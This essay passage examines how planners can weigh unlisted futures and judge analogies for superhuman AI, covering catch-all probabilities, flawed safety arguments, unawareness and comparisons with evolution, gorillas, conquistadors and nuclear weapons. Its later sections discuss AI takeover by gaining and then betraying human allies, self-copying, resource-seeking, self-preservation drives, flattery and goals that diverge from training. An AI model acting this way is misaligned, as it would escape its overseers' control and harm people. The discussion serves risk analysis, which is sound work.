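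Some of the stories correctly predict who goes to war but not how the war starts. In the one that ends with only Iran and the United States at war, Iran masses its forces and strikes first. But in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then fired missiles at an American base in Qatar. The difference might not matter to a planner deciding which trade routes to protect, but it would matter a lot to a diplomat trying to prevent the war.

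The program also omits possible futures in ways its users could easily miss. Only the six countries can act, so no story can include Hamas, whose attack on Israel in October 2023 led to a regional conflict that drew in Iran. The rule against expected endings excludes peace, because none of the pairs was at war at the start. Tetlock's experts gave too little probability to the status quo after imagining alternatives, and this program leaves it off the list entirely.

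Polyscene gives no probabilities, so its users have to supply them. Someone who treated its eight outcomes as equally likely would put the chance of war between Iran and the United States at 50 percent, because that war appears in four of them. War between Russia and Ukraine appears in one, so it would get 12.5 percent. These numbers reflect how many combinations the program could reach in five steps, which depends partly on how its authors described the events, so they are not evidence that one war was four times as likely as the other.

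## How much weight to give outcomes nobody has listed

A planner who ends a list of futures with "anything else" still has to decide how likely that entry is. People tend to give it too little probability (pruning bias), but they need some idea of the right probability to correct for this. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several ways to set it, and some of them doubt that a single number makes sense.

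### The entry that completes the list

Probabilities must add up to one over all the possibilities. The statistician George Barnard objected in 1962 that scientists can never list every hypothesis that might explain their data, in remarks reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Adding "something else" as a catch-all hypothesis completes the list on paper, but the philosopher Abner Shimony saw that this leaves a harder problem. To learn from evidence, people need to know how probable that evidence would be under each hypothesis, and nobody can say how probable it would be under "something else".

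Suppose a patient has an unusual rash. Before seeing it, her doctor would have given 60 percent to illness A, 30 percent to illness B and 10 percent to something else. A causes such a rash in 10 percent of patients, and B in 20 percent. The doctor multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the rash and compares the results. The result is 0.06 for both A and B. For "something else", it is 0.1 times the chance that an unlisted illness causes the rash, which the doctor doesn't know. If that chance is 1 percent, the probability of "something else" falls to less than 1 percent. If unlisted illnesses always cause the rash, it rises to 45 percent.

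A and B are equally likely in both cases, so the doctor can still compare the illnesses on her list, but she can't tell whether each has a probability of 50 percent or 27 percent. She could do better if researchers discovered a new disease that causes rashes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic*, they would then take that disease out of the catch-all, leaving a smaller one.

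Officials who follow AI have the same difficulty. A sudden fall in the price of computing power may favour rapid over gradual progress, but they can't say whether it makes an unlisted future more or less likely.

### Theories that nobody had thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that in fundamental science, the truth has often turned out to be something nobody had thought of. Scientists commonly accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. The physicist Pierre Duhem had raised this worry earlier, asking, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" (quoted in Konstantinou 2022, *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*).

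One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin, who thought the parts of a parent's body gave off particles that shaped the same parts of the child. Darwin didn't seriously consider that parents and children might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material. Stanford's general claim, as Votsis summarises it in a review of the book, is that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the available evidence supported about as well as their own. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too.

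Mizrahi, in *An Absurd Consequence of Stanford's New Induction over the History of Science*, applies this reasoning to Stanford's own argument. Philosophers have regularly overlooked serious objections to their own arguments, so there is probably a serious objection to Stanford's that nobody has thought of, and by Stanford's own standard people shouldn't believe his conclusion. This shouldn't reassure planners much, because someone who accepts both arguments should be less sure of everything, and a larger catch-all is a reasonable way to express that doubt.

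Planners can take more comfort in knowing that a false theory may still predict well enough. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but engineers still use Newton's to design bridges. An alternative that nobody has thought of matters to planners only if it would change the result they care about. The history of science is therefore a good reason to give the catch-all a probability above zero, but it doesn't show how far above.

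### When the argument might be flawed

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a disaster if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

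Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed, the risk of disaster is one in a thousand. The second part of the sum is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The first part is about one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

It is not harsh to estimate that one argument in a thousand fails. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists also make mistakes when they know the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution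 of one form of lithium.

The formula grew out of a dispute about particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. An influential paper put the risk from one American collider below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth's survival of natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

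*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist speaking about Europe's Large Hadron Collider mentioned an even smaller risk, less than 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small adds essentially nothing to the sum, so the risk depends almost entirely on what happens if the physicist's reasoning is wrong.

Unfortunately, that is the part people know least about. With a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the result varies enormously:

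| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed, which is the catch-all problem again. They suggest working backwards from the risk that society is willing to accept. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the European collider, and the safety argument had a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought that nobody should assume this without further argument. The collider has since run for years without a disaster, but people should have expected that whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

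Ord and colleagues answer the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that nobody knows of any way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks balance. They also say that finding independent arguments makes the allowance for error smaller. Having several arguments helps much less if a single fault can defeat them all, as with the emergency cooling systems at Browns Ferry.

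The correction matters less for AI than for colliders. As *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes, the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and adding one in a million to 10 percent makes almost no difference. But the formula also applies to arguments that a disaster is nearly certain. Suppose an argument makes disaster 99 percent likely, a reader thinks it has a 30 percent chance of being flawed, and she would otherwise put the risk at 10 percent. Her total should be 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 10, or about 72 percent. Anyone who finds Yudkowsky and Soares mostly convincing should make a similar, fairly large adjustment, because so much of their case depends on how training shapes an AI's preferences.

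### Counting the kinds of incident seen only once

If people have already recorded some surprises, they can use the record to estimate how many are still to come. Suppose a regulator has 50 reports of AI systems causing trouble and sorts them by kind. Ten of them are the only example of their kind. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on breaking German codes in the Second World War, developed a simple way to estimate the chance that the next report will be of a new kind:

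kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of reports = 10 ÷ 50 = 20%.

To see why this works, suppose we set aside one of the 50 reports at random and treat it as if it had just arrived. There is a 10 in 50 chance that none of the other 49 is like it.

The method assumes that new reports are drawn at random from the same source as the old ones. This assumption fails when the technology changes. Someone who had read fifty reports of chatbots giving bad advice would still know little about what would happen if companies let AI systems run their bank accounts. For general superhuman AI there are no reports, so the calculation becomes zero divided by zero and gives no estimate.

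The regulator can check how badly the assumption fails by applying the method to the first 25 reports and seeing what share of the next few were new in kind. If the method predicted 20 percent and the true share was 40, the technology is probably changing too fast for past reports to be a reliable guide. The result also depends on how she sorts the reports, since treating bad medical advice and bad legal advice as separate kinds could produce more kinds seen only once. The method also doesn't estimate how much harm a new kind of outcome will do.

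### Counting past surprises

A planner can also look at earlier decisions and count how often something important happened that nobody had listed. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), argue that people can learn from experience which situations are likely to surprise them, especially new or very complicated ones. Early industrialists did not consider that their factories might change the climate. The people who built Iceland's first hydropower plant in 1904 presumably did not think about climate change either, although it is now one of the best reasons for preferring hydropower to coal.

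Suppose an official examines 20 past decisions about major new technologies. In eight of them, a consequence nobody had listed later proved important enough to have affected the choice. She could then start from a 40 percent chance that the same will happen with AI.

For this simple calculation to work, she needs to know what people listed at the time, because almost everything looks foreseeable afterwards. She has to choose the 20 cases without regard to how they turned out, or she will include too many famous disasters and too few uneventful cases. Enough time must also have passed for each technology's surprises to emerge, and the effect of burning coal on the climate took more than a century to become widely known. Superhuman AI also has to resemble the technologies she chose. Even with a reliable figure of 40 percent, she would not know whether the surprise will be welcome, as it was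 for Iceland.

### When a new possibility turns up

Economists and philosophers use the term "unawareness" to mean failing to consider some possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson apply it both to people who lack a concept and to people who have forgotten something familiar, because the effect on a decision is the same.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, for revising probabilities when a person learns of a possibility she hadn't considered. She should lower her old probabilities to make up for the new one, while keeping the ratios between them the same. Suppose a forecaster gives 60 percent to gradual AI progress and 40 percent to rapid progress. A colleague then points out that a war could destroy the chip factories and stop progress altogether, and the forecaster gives this 10 percent. To keep the 3 to 2 ratio between the other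 two possibilities, she lowers gradual progress to 54 percent and rapid progress to 36 percent.

Steele and Stefánsson give an example where following this rule would be a mistake. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You should now find an affair less likely *compared with* an innocent friendship, because you know of a possible innocent reason for the visit.

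The forecaster could be in a similar position. If she thinks a war is more likely when one country races ahead, she should take most of the 10 percent from rapid progress, and she might end up with 58 percent for gradual progress and 32 percent for rapid. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the old ratios should stay the same only when the new possibility has no bearing on the comparison. They doubt that any general rule covers the other cases.

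### Leaving room in advance

Reverse Bayesianism applies only after someone has thought of the missing possibility, but a person who expects to be surprised can also prepare beforehand. Steele and Stefánsson don't think anyone can make sense of a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be. They suggest a more modest one that covers the possibilities a person suspects she has left out.

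Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried it on the necessary scale, and its side effects are mostly unknown. A minister might prefer spraying in every future she can describe and still reasonably decide against it. Suppose spraying brings a benefit of 10 in the futures on her list and a loss of 300 if something unlisted goes wrong. Spraying is then worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is below 10 ÷ 310, or about 3 percent. The loss of 300 is a guess, but she can use the calculation to see what she would have to believe to go ahead.

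They also propose Awareness Reflection, the principle that a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have once she is aware of more. Suppose a planner now puts the risk of an AI disaster at 10 percent and thinks next month's workshop is equally likely to leave her estimate there or raise it to 30 percent. She should then move to 20 percent today. Someone who ignored this principle could accept a set of bets that would lose money whatever happened. The principle applies only to someone who trusts her future self to reason as well as she does now.

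If a team writes scenarios regularly and each of its last six workshops made its members more worried, they should ask whether they expect the seventh to do the same. If they do, they should already be more worried.

### One number, a range or no judgment

Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) hold that nobody can judge the probability of a possibility that no one has ever imagined. People who still want to include such possibilities disagree about whether to use one number or a range.

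Suppose a government is deciding whether to sign a treaty on AI. It gives the futures it has listed a total probability of 90 percent, and in those futures it expects a benefit of 10 from signing and 0 from not signing. It gives the other 10 percent to "anything else", where the treaty could help or do harm.

| Effect of the treaty in unlisted futures | Expected benefit of signing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
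| Zero, because good and bad surprises cancel out | 9 | Sign |
| Anywhere from −50 to +50 | 4 to 14 | Sign |
| Anywhere from −200 to +200 | −11 to +29 | None |

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill prefer a single number. They think missing possibilities are no more of a problem in principle than ordinary uncertainty, because in both cases people lack information and can still weigh what they have. Others add that the unlisted effects should count as zero on average, since nobody knows whether they are good or bad.

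Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers any single number for this weight arbitrary. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that the possibilities people think of are a biased sample, because someone eager to act will notice reasons to act, and people who read and talk to one another will notice the same things. DiGiovanni also rejects the idea that the unlisted effects cancel out. When people discover a new way for a policy to backfire, they should change their estimate of how many remain undiscovered, but it is unclear by how much.

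DiGiovanni would count one option as better than another only if it does better under every reasonable choice of numbers. He applies this test to AI control, research on keeping AI systems in check even if they have the wrong goals. He estimates that working on it might make a takeover by AI systems with their own values up to two percentage points less likely, or one point more likely, for example by making companies complacent. He says these figures are "pulled out of thin air", and that their arbitrariness is his point. He concludes that people who care equally about everyone, however far away or far in the future, have no reason on those grounds to prefer any action to any other.

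That conclusion is narrower than it sounds. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) says that people still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion. He also accepts that people can trust their judgment about more local goals if they understand how things work and have succeeded in similar cases. A hospital preparing for power cuts meets both conditions. A government preparing for superhuman AI has no record of success, but it doesn't need to weigh the welfare of everyone who will ever live. Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that the line between cases where people can trust a best guess and cases where they should suspend judgment is unclear, and the government seems to be near that line.

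The usual argument against refusing to compare options is that other people can exploit anyone who does so. Suppose someone can't compare a job in London with a job in Paris. She swaps the London job for the Paris one, then swaps that for the London job at slightly lower pay, since she can't compare those two either. She ends up with a worse job than she started with. DiGiovanni replies that the argument assumes she must ignore her earlier choices. If she remembers that she gave up the better-paid London job, she can refuse the second swap.

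In August 2026, DiGiovanni's argument was the subject of an essay competition, which drew 76 entries according to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*. Elliott Thornley won first prize for showing that even someone who uses ranges can rule out some options. Suppose a researcher can stay at an AI laboratory, leave to campaign for a pause, or divide her time between the two. She considers two forecasts reasonable:

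| | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the laboratory | 10 | 0 |
| Campaign for a pause | 0 | 10 |
| Divide her time | 4 | 4 |
| Flip a coin between staying and campaigning | 5 | 5 |

Under both forecasts, flipping a coin is better for the researcher than dividing her time. That gives her a reason to prefer the coin flip, so at least some preferences are justified. One of the judges, Jesse Clifton, found this neat but wasn't persuaded that it helps much in practice. The researcher still can't compare staying with campaigning, and an option that is best under one forecast may be terrible under another.

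Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objected that DiGiovanni's rule is too sensitive to extreme assumptions. In the treaty example, the rule favours signing if the worst possible effect in unlisted futures is −89, but doesn't settle the choice if it is −91. Vinding would prefer to measure how strong the case for an option is. One of his measures divides the gap between the midpoints of the two options' ranges by half their combined width. For the treaty this is 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8, with the narrow range and 9 ÷ 20, or 0.45, with the wide one, so the case for signing becomes weaker without disappearing. Clifton doubted that anyone could say where the ranges end precisely enough to use such a measure.

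The judges reported that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and credits Clifton with some of the argument's key points. Another entry, *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026), suggests that people are often unaware of a possibility only because they haven't had time to work out what their knowledge implies. On this view, they can estimate how much they are missing and keep thinking until that amount is small enough. That seems right for the forecaster who forgot about war. More thinking would not have helped Lord Kelvin, who calculated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have allowed for heat from radioactivity because nobody had discovered it.

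The dispute affects how people spend money. Someone who trusts a single best estimate should fund whatever has the highest expected value, even if the reasons are strange and the benefits remote. Someone who sets aside consequences she can't judge will tend to favour causes with nearer and clearer benefits. Someone who uses ranges may prefer to save money or pay for research until the ranges narrow, though DiGiovanni doubts that these choices avoid the problem either. Toby Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* concludes that people may as well assume the argument is wrong, because if it is right, they have no good reason to choose one action over another.

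A government can sometimes avoid choosing between a single estimate and a range by changing the option it is considering. With the numbers above, the treaty is worth signing under every assumption as long as the harm in unlisted futures can't exceed 90. Officials may have no idea how large that harm could be, but they could add a clause that lets any country leave at six months' notice. If the clause limited the harm to 50, people who use either method could agree to sign.

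## Which comparisons carry over to superhuman AI

Officials who can't list every possible future often start by asking what superhuman AI would be like. People who worry about it tend to mention gorillas, conquistadors or the atomic bomb, while those who expect a slow transition mention electricity. Each comparison applies something from a familiar case to one that nobody has seen. Historians know why electrification was slow, so anyone can ask whether the same cause is at work in AI, and the more alarming comparisons need the same check.

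### How an analogy supports a conclusion

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that it was "not unreasonable to think" that other planets had inhabitants, because they orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, as the Earth does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out his argument by listing features of the Earth in one column and the matching features of Mars in another, a layout that the philosopher Mary Hesse introduced in 1966.

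Some features are known likenesses between the Earth and Mars, such as orbiting the sun. Others are known differences, such as the much thinner air on Mars. The rest are open, meaning that the Earth has them but nobody knows whether Mars does. John Maynard Keynes had earlier called these three groups the positive, negative and neutral analogy. Life is one of the open features, and Reid used the known likenesses to guess whether Mars has it.

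But a long list of similarities may be useless. Hesse also asked how the features within one column are connected, especially whether the shared features help to cause the one in question. The Earth's rotation probably has something to do with why it has life, but liquid water is a much bigger part of the reason.

Paul Bartha, a more recent philosopher, says that whoever offers an analogy must explain how the shared features are linked to the conclusion in the known case. There must also be no known difference that would break this link in the new case. In 1934 a pharmacologist noticed that a new compound, chemically similar to morphine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect he had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it would also relieve pain, and it did. A few similarities were enough because they were closely connected with how morphine works.

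Some differences even strengthen a comparison. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they could live on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica but better for life, because the microbes survive despite the cold.

Analogies also differ in whether they are meant to show that an idea is worth taking seriously or that it is probable. A few people have survived falls from aeroplanes without a parachute. One such case is enough to show that survival is possible, but to estimate how likely it is, we also need to know how many people fell. Arguments about AI often shift from one of these conclusions to the other.

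### Fifty-five things that AI is like

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He sorts them into five groups:

- what AI is, such as a brain, an alien or a trick
- how it works, such as an evolutionary process or "autocomplete on steroids"
- how people relate to it, such as a tool, an animal or a child of humanity
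- what people use it for, such as a judge, a weapon or a new kind of electricity
- its unintended effects, such as pollution

Different comparisons draw attention to different policies. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in war, and these comparisons have different implications for whether such weapons are legal.

Maas cites a 2011 experiment by the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky on how much such wording matters. People who read about crime as a "beast" mostly recommended tougher law enforcement. People who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on measures like those in public health, though a smaller majority of them still preferred law enforcement.

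He warns that a comparison can hide an important feature of a technology or suggest one it doesn't have. For example, people who want to publish AI research openly sometimes compare it with computer security, where publishing a flaw has usually helped defenders more than attackers because defenders can fix the flaw. If an AI system exploits people's trust in a familiar voice, no company can send out a fix for that, so the comparison fails Bartha's test.

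Maas also says that an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems fair for a metaphor that helps people talk about a subject, but it is too generous for an analogy that supports a forecast, because the forecast can fail.

### Whether analogies improve forecasts

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who had found that role-play improves predictions of conflicts, also tested forecasting by analogy. In their procedure, experts list as many similar past cases as they can, rate how similar each one is, and say which possible outcome of the present conflict matches how each one ended. Someone else then works out a forecast from the answers, for example by choosing the outcome that matches the most similar case. This prevents an expert from settling on a forecast first and then finding a precedent for it.

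Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, compared the procedure with unaided judgment on decisions in eight conflicts:

| Who made the forecast | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Experts without the procedure | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Experts who thought of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

The unaided experts did little better than chance, and collaborating didn't help. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, from INFORMS, a society of operations researchers, reports on a related study in which unaided experts were right in 28 percent of their high-confidence forecasts and 41 percent of their low-confidence ones.

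Structured analogies help forecasters, although most forecasts made with them were still wrong. They probably help less with superhuman AI. Disputes between companies or governments resemble one another, and experts have taken part in many of them, but nobody has direct experience of a general system more capable than people, and experts have no agreed list of outcomes to match analogies against.

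The procedure also depends on how people describe the problem. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but called the execution "disturbingly flawed" in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013). Anyone who searches history for "alarms" will mostly find false ones, because people remember a warning that came true as a discovery. A search for precedents to "AI doom" would be biased toward false alarms in the same way, while a search for precedents to "reckless technologies" would be biased toward cases where the danger was real.

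### Human evolution

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats human evolution as a precedent for a sudden change in an AI's abilities and goals. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he points out that humans reached the Moon without many generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. An AI might likewise become extremely good at physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in its most impressive feats. Natural selection also favoured apes that left many descendants, but humans don't try to have as many as possible. They eat because they are hungry, have sex because it feels good, and often use contraception. Soares fears that an AI's goals would similarly diverge from what it was trained to pursue, at about the time its abilities suddenly improved. People call this combination the "sharp left turn".

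Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that human abilities leapt ahead but thinks the cause was peculiar to evolution. An animal learns all its life, but nearly everything it learned is lost when it dies. Only its genes carry over, and natural selection changes those slightly in each generation. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, which adds up to about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step.

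Then people began to pass on what they had learned, through speech and imitation. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survived, culture would advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution. On this account, brains had been improving smoothly, and the leap came when people stopped wasting so much of what they learned.

AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they already use most of their computing power for the learning itself. They do train new models from scratch, but each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 percent as much as the newest. Saving everything the earlier models had learned would be useful, but it wouldn't make progress thousands of times faster.

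Pope concludes that nobody should mention evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because their causes seldom apply exactly to AI. That is a fair objection to a total ban, but Pope's main point still holds. A past case is weak evidence about AI if its cause is absent there, just as someone whose house has no gas learns very little about his own risk from a gas fire next door. The evolutionary precedent supports only the modest lesson that removing a bottleneck can speed up progress enormously, and AI developers may have bottlenecks they haven't noticed.

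Pope thinks very fast progress could come from AI systems that do AI research or gather their own training data, though he expects the change to be less abrupt than the human one and easier to study in advance. AI companies have since handed over a growing share of their research to AI, which makes this the main thing to watch for anyone worried about a leap. Developers have also trained models to reason at length before answering, which is a little more like an animal learning during its life. But training can correct the reasoning itself, while natural selection could not act directly on an animal's thoughts.

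The comparison of goals has different weaknesses. Each person alive today has a new brain that learned from the modern world, contraception included, so Pope compares ancient and modern people to two separately trained systems, not to one system that behaved well in training and badly afterwards. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that natural selection shapes genes, which could hardly make every adult want something as abstract as spreading them. Developers adjust the trained network directly, so they have much finer control.

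*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts humans as an evolutionary success because there are now more than eight billion of them. A reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* gave what seems a better description: people have far more children than chance would produce, but far fewer than they could. An AI that met its developers' goals about as well as people maximize their number of children might be quite useful and still do things the developers would hate.

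Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts the weak conclusion that a process which selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. One example is enough to establish that this can happen, but not to estimate how often it would happen in AI, and there is now better evidence. Reports from Ukraine are a better guide to the number of deaths in the war there than the average for all wars. Similarly, the experiment in which an agent learned to collect keys instead of opening chests shows directly that an AI's goals can differ from what its trainers intended.

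### People and gorillas

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people could keep control of their future alongside more intelligent machines. Gorillas and people had common ancestors about ten million years ago. A gorilla is far stronger than a person, but people now decide whether gorillas have a forest to live in.

The link between intelligence and control is real but indirect. One unarmed person would probably lose a fight with a gorilla. People gained control over a very long time by talking, accumulating knowledge, making tools and working together in large numbers. Kapoor and Narayanan would add that people will have AI among their tools. But an AI trained on what people have written doesn't have to spend thousands of years accumulating that knowledge.

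Critics have focused on motives. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the wish to dominate is typical of creatures that evolved by natural selection, because they had to compete with rivals to survive. It argues that AI, which developers select for usefulness, is more likely to flatter people than to enslave them, and that the danger is that it will confirm unrealistic beliefs. By contrast, according to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will act on AI systems too and give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources.

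Who is right depends on what determines which AI systems spread. While customers and developers decide, the systems that please them most spread most. If AI systems could copy themselves and pay for their own computers without anyone's approval, those best at persisting would become more common, whether or not people liked them.

Russell's gorilla comparison can still apply to an AI that has no wish to dominate. Gorillas lost much of their forest because people wanted farmland, timber and minerals, though hardly anyone wished the gorillas harm. An AI that sought resources as a means to some other goal (instrumental convergence) could harm people in a similar way.

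The most important difference is that gorillas didn't design people. They couldn't decide what the first humans learned, test them for dangerous behaviour, or stop creating them. AI developers can do all of this, though not perfectly. Gorillas also haven't fared equally badly everywhere. Mountain gorillas have increased from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000 because people decided to protect them. So the comparison is a good reason to care a great deal about what a superhuman AI would want, but it isn't evidence of what that would be.

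### Small forces that conquered empires

Some people think an AI could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined. Daniel Kokotajlo argued against them in 2020, five years before *AI 2027*, using three conquests from the early sixteenth century. His figures, as Kokotajlo gives them, are striking:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people.
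- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor at their first meeting.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513.

The conquerors had better weapons than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. The conquerors knew little about the places they invaded, and they often fought one another. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him.

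Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as largely diplomatic. An invader wins a small fight, gains allies, uses them to win a larger fight, and so on. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. An AI might similarly begin with human supporters who took its advice because it helped them against their rivals.

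Some readers replied that disease explained most of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés was well into his campaign, that it also killed his allies, and that plague played no part in Afonso's success. He admitted that the Spaniards exploited the chaos disease caused. The Inca empire was already suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived.

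Historians have a more basic objection, that the small forces didn't conquer the empires on their own. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, rejects the idea that a few Spaniards brought down great empires with astonishing speed. In Publishers Weekly's summary of the book, the Spaniards had so many local allies that the conquest was in many respects a civil war. In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist Jason Sharman also gives much of the credit for early European expansion to local support, and even more to the Europeans' deference to powerful states elsewhere. Kokotajlo's own account includes Inca resistance that lasted until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

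This objection weakens the popular story more than Kokotajlo's, because he also says that allies were decisive. The Tlaxcalans had sensible reasons to join Cortés against the Aztecs, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies, which is close to what he fears from AI. Sharman's point about deference is harder for him to answer, because it suggests that small European forces usually had to defer to local states that were strong and united.

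The cases also can't show how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo says he predicted a third example and found Afonso by looking for one, which is a small point in his favour, but he was looking for a success. Asked about failures, he mentioned half a dozen to a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Counting those, the success rate in the Americas was between 2 in 8 and 2 in 14. He would put it at 2 in 2, counting only expeditions that reached a major empire. There were clear failures elsewhere. Afonso attacked the port of Aden in 1513 but could not take it, and Chinese fleets drove off the Portuguese a few years later.

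Suppose a planner thinks there is a 40 percent chance that an AI could take over without overwhelming strength, and a 10 percent chance that one would do so if it could. Leaving aside AIs that do have overwhelming strength, she puts the chance of a takeover at 4 percent. If she becomes certain from the conquistadors' example that overwhelming strength isn't necessary, her estimate rises to 10 percent. The example shouldn't raise it any further, because Cortés's conquest isn't evidence about whether an AI would try to take over or whether people would notice in time.

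People have two advantages over AI that the Aztecs lacked against Cortés. They own the computers an AI system runs on and can switch them off, and they have read about Cortés, while the Aztecs could not have read about anyone like him. But an AI would also have an advantage over Cortés, because it could make thousands of copies of itself instead of having to recruit people.

### Nuclear weapons

In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Twelve years later the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities. Russell likes this story, which shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is possible and that a dangerous technology can follow quickly. It doesn't show that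 such cases are common, since experts have also dismissed many ideas that never worked.

The atomic bomb is a better precedent for how rivals behave. American scientists began work on it largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. Late in 1944, American investigators found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued. Secrecy and fear of a rival caused this, and both are common among AI companies and governments.

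A nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody sets it off, and deterrence works by threatening the people who control the weapons. A superhuman AI with aims of its own might have nobody in control, so in this respect the comparison with nuclear weapons understates the danger. The comparison also makes most AI systems seem more dangerous than they are, because they do ordinary work such as writing letters, and nuclear weapons have no such everyday use.

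People also cite nuclear weapons as evidence that governments can control a dangerous technology. In 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, of the research institute Chatham House, replied that the nuclear model wouldn't work for AI.

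Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. It is hard to say how much the inspections contributed, because alliances and the cost of a bomb also discouraged countries from building one.

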